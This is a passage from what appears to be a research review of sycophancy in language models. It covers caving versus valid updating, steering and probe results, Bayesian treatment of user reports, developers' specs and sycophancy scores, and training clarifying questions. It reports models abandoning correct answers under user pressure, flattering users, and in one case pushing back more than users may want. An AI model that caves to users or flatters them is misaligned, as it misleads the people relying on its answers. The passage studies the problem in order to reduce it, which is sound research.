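Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often users are right. Let $q$ be the share of disagreements in which the user is right, $x$ the reduction in caving and $y$ the reduction in valid updating. Training then improves the overall result only if

$$(1-q)\,x > q\,y, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q < \frac{x}{x+y}$$

When evidence is presented as the user's opinion, resistance training does more harm than good if users are right in more than about 40% of disagreements. That limit is 32.9 / (32.9 + 48.9), using the figures in the table. People who say they have submitted an application are almost always right, so even a small loss of trust in such statements would outweigh a large reduction in caving. This calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad, and nobody has measured the loss of trust for statements about users' own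 lives.

Ma and colleagues also looked for the parts of each model that drive caving and valid updating. They found that the neurons and attention heads involved overlapped substantially, and that the steering directions for the two behaviours were partly aligned. Making the directions perpendicular before steering helped a little on one dataset, but only in some models. Mohsin and colleagues, by contrast, report that each of their five rewards affects a separate aspect of behaviour. Both results could hold, because two behaviours can rely on some of the same neurons and still respond differently to training.

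### Longer replies and the ability to reconsider

Some of the conflict may come from tests that cut the model's reply short. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, had four small open models answer multiple-choice questions, then objected with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could write a reply before giving a final answer. For Qwen3-4B, the permitted length made a large difference:

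| Longest reply allowed | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

The drop of 1.3 points could be due to chance. With longer replies, the model abandoned somewhat more correct answers but corrected far more wrong ones. A benchmark that counted only abandoned correct answers would rate the longer replies as more sycophantic, even though they were more accurate overall.

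Lee also fitted a probe to predict which wrong answers the model would correct. With short replies, the same probe helped predict which correct answers the model would abandon, which is consistent with a general readiness to change answers driving both behaviours. With full replies, the probe did not improve predictions of abandonment based on the model's confidence. The two behaviours therefore seem not to share a cause when the model has room to reason.

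Beigi and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning often made sycophancy worse, which seems to contradict this. But they tested older models and measured only how well the models stayed truthful when given misleading input, so their main results would not have shown a gain in self-correction.

Steering didn't separate caving from self-correction in Lee's tests. Steering Qwen3-4B strongly against changing its answers cut caving from 6.1% to zero, but also cut self-correction from 13.8% to 1.5%. But the model answered without reasoning in this test, which is the condition where the two behaviours overlap most.

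Lee then tried steering only when the model's first answer was probably right. This would have raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 6.9 points if Lee had known exactly which answers were right, but with an automatic estimate the gain was at most 0.4 points. Nobody seems to have tried a similar switch for users' statements about themselves, though it might be easier to build. It would only have to distinguish statements about the user's own actions, such as "I've submitted it", from other claims, such as "7 × 8 is 54", and the wording usually makes the difference clear.

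### Believing a report and doubting a claim

A model doesn't need two separate attitudes to handle these statements correctly, because Bayes' rule covers both. If $F$ is the thing the user claims and $u$ is the user's statement, the odds of $F$ after hearing it are

$$\frac{P(F \mid u)}{P(\text{not } F \mid u)} = \frac{P(u \mid F)}{P(u \mid \text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the user is to make the statement if it is true. With invented but plausible numbers, the two examples come out very differently:

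| Statement | Probability beforehand | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've submitted it" | 10% | 100 | 92% |
| "7 × 8 is 54" | 0.1% | 2 | 0.2% |

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari et al., 2026) uses a similar Bayesian framework to separate sycophancy from rational updating. A model is sycophantic if its beliefs move further towards the user than the user's statement justifies, and stubborn if they don't move far enough. Wei's synthetic examples in effect teach a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that what the user says is not evidence. That is appropriate for those examples but would be a serious mistake for the grant application.

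Instructions can have the same problem. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) includes a test prompt with the line "Treat the user's claims as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree." An assistant that followed this literally might treat "submitted it an hour ago" as unconfirmed and keep responding as if the work might be unfinished. Limiting the instruction to claims about the outside world would be safer.

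*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that telling models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Having models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero in six models, without making them less responsive to real evidence.

The method removes the influence of how the user frames a question. The answer to an arithmetic problem should be the same whichever number the user favours, but the pasta reply goes wrong because it is the same whether or not the user has submitted the application. A developer using this method would need to make sure the model treats a user's report about their own evening as evidence, not as framing to ignore.

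These studies measure resistance and belief separately in several ways, but they mostly use questions whose answers can be looked up. A direct test for finished tasks would also need to measure how often the reply respects true reports about the user's own situation and how often it accepts false factual claims. Pulipaka and colleagues' benchmark comes closest, and in it an instruction to put accuracy first had this kind of drawback.

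### Written principles and developers' own tests

Developers also write down how their models should behave and train them on those principles. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own replies according to a list of principles, then judges which of two replies follows them better. Those judgements replace some human ratings in preference training. The reward therefore depends on how well the principles cover a given case and how well the judging model applies them.

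In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which contains its principles, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions where their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what someone wants.

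This subsection applies directly to the grant example, where a model has to infer from the context that the user no longer wants help with the application. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec is similar to the old one in practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he also criticises many of the new examples because several reasons point to the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A saved memory that the user is preparing an application, followed by a brief "all done", would make a more useful example.

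Under an earlier version of the Spec, from February 2025, the wording of a question should not change the facts in a model's answer. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter users, and to interpret their requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Suggesting a quick dinner to someone who only asked for dinner could count as too liberal.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the report published with the model in August 2025, describes scoring replies for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward in training. In OpenAI's own test on a fixed set of messages, the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. Neither test measured whether the model still accepted valid corrections.

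In December 2025, Anthropic reported a harder test, in which newer models continued real conversations where an earlier model's replies had already been problematic. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately 37% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic attributed Haiku's better result to training that emphasised pushing back, which users could find excessive. This is some evidence that developers face the same trade-off in commercial models. Both companies have released newer models since, so the scores are out of date.

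### Asking instead of guessing

An assistant that doesn't know what the user wants could ask. Training for this usually starts with a request that lacks some necessary detail. *When and What to Ask* (2026) removes details from complete questions and lists what is missing. A judging model then checks whether the assistant's questions cover the list and whether its final answer is right. The paper also creates training conversations in which the user makes a misleading claim that the assistant should correct.

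Another approach rewards questions for the information they bring in. In general, the information gain of a question is the expected fall in uncertainty about what the user wants:

$$\text{gain}(q) = H(Y) - \sum_a P(a)\, H(Y \mid a)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, $Y$ is what the user wants and $a$ is a possible answer to the question $q$. If the user is equally likely to want a quick dinner or a slow one, asking which they prefer gains one bit of information. If every answer leaves the odds unchanged, the gain is zero.

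*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains Qwen2.5 models with a reward based on information gain. Training begins with example conversations and continues with GRPO, and the models can ask up to three questions per conversation. GPT-4o plays the user and is told what that user wants. The simulated user's aim stays the same throughout, so the models aren't trained on cases where the user has already achieved it.

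In *SpeakRL* (2025), training a model on when and what to ask raised its task success rate and shortened its dialogues. A well-chosen question can shorten a conversation by preventing a wrong attempt and the correction that follows. But a wrong dinner suggestion is only a minor inconvenience to the user, so asking first helps less there.

An assistant can also reopen a finished topic by asking about it. "Are you still working on the application?" makes the user repeat what they have just said. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which trains Qwen3-8B to ask questions about software tasks, includes a check that could catch such questions. A larger model tries to answer the assistant's question using only the context already available, and if it can, the question is redundant.

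That check and information gain rule out different questions in the grant conversation:

| Possible question | Already answered? | Could the answer change the recipe? |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you still working on the application?" | Yes | Hardly |
| "Do you have any allergies?" | Yes | Yes |
| "Has the funder confirmed that it arrived?" | No | No |
| "How long do you want to spend cooking?" | No | Yes |

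Only the question about cooking time passes both tests, and even that may not be worth asking. A reward can include a penalty for each question, and a 2025 method by Berant and colleagues makes this penalty adjustable. Suppose that a 40-minute recipe would suit 80% of the people who ask. Asking first could raise this to 100%, but everyone would answer a question to help the remaining 20%. If the penalty for an extra turn is a quarter of the penalty for an unsuitable recipe, the assistant should just suggest the recipe.

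The right penalty for asking a question is hard to learn from simulated users, who answer every question and never get annoyed. The penalty should also be higher when the question is about a task the user has said is finished, unless the new request depends on that task. If the user asks for help with an email to the funder, the assistant can reasonably ask whether the funder has confirmed receipt. If the user asks for a dinner recipe, the assistant can put the cooking time at the top instead of asking how long they have, and a user who wants something quicker can say so.
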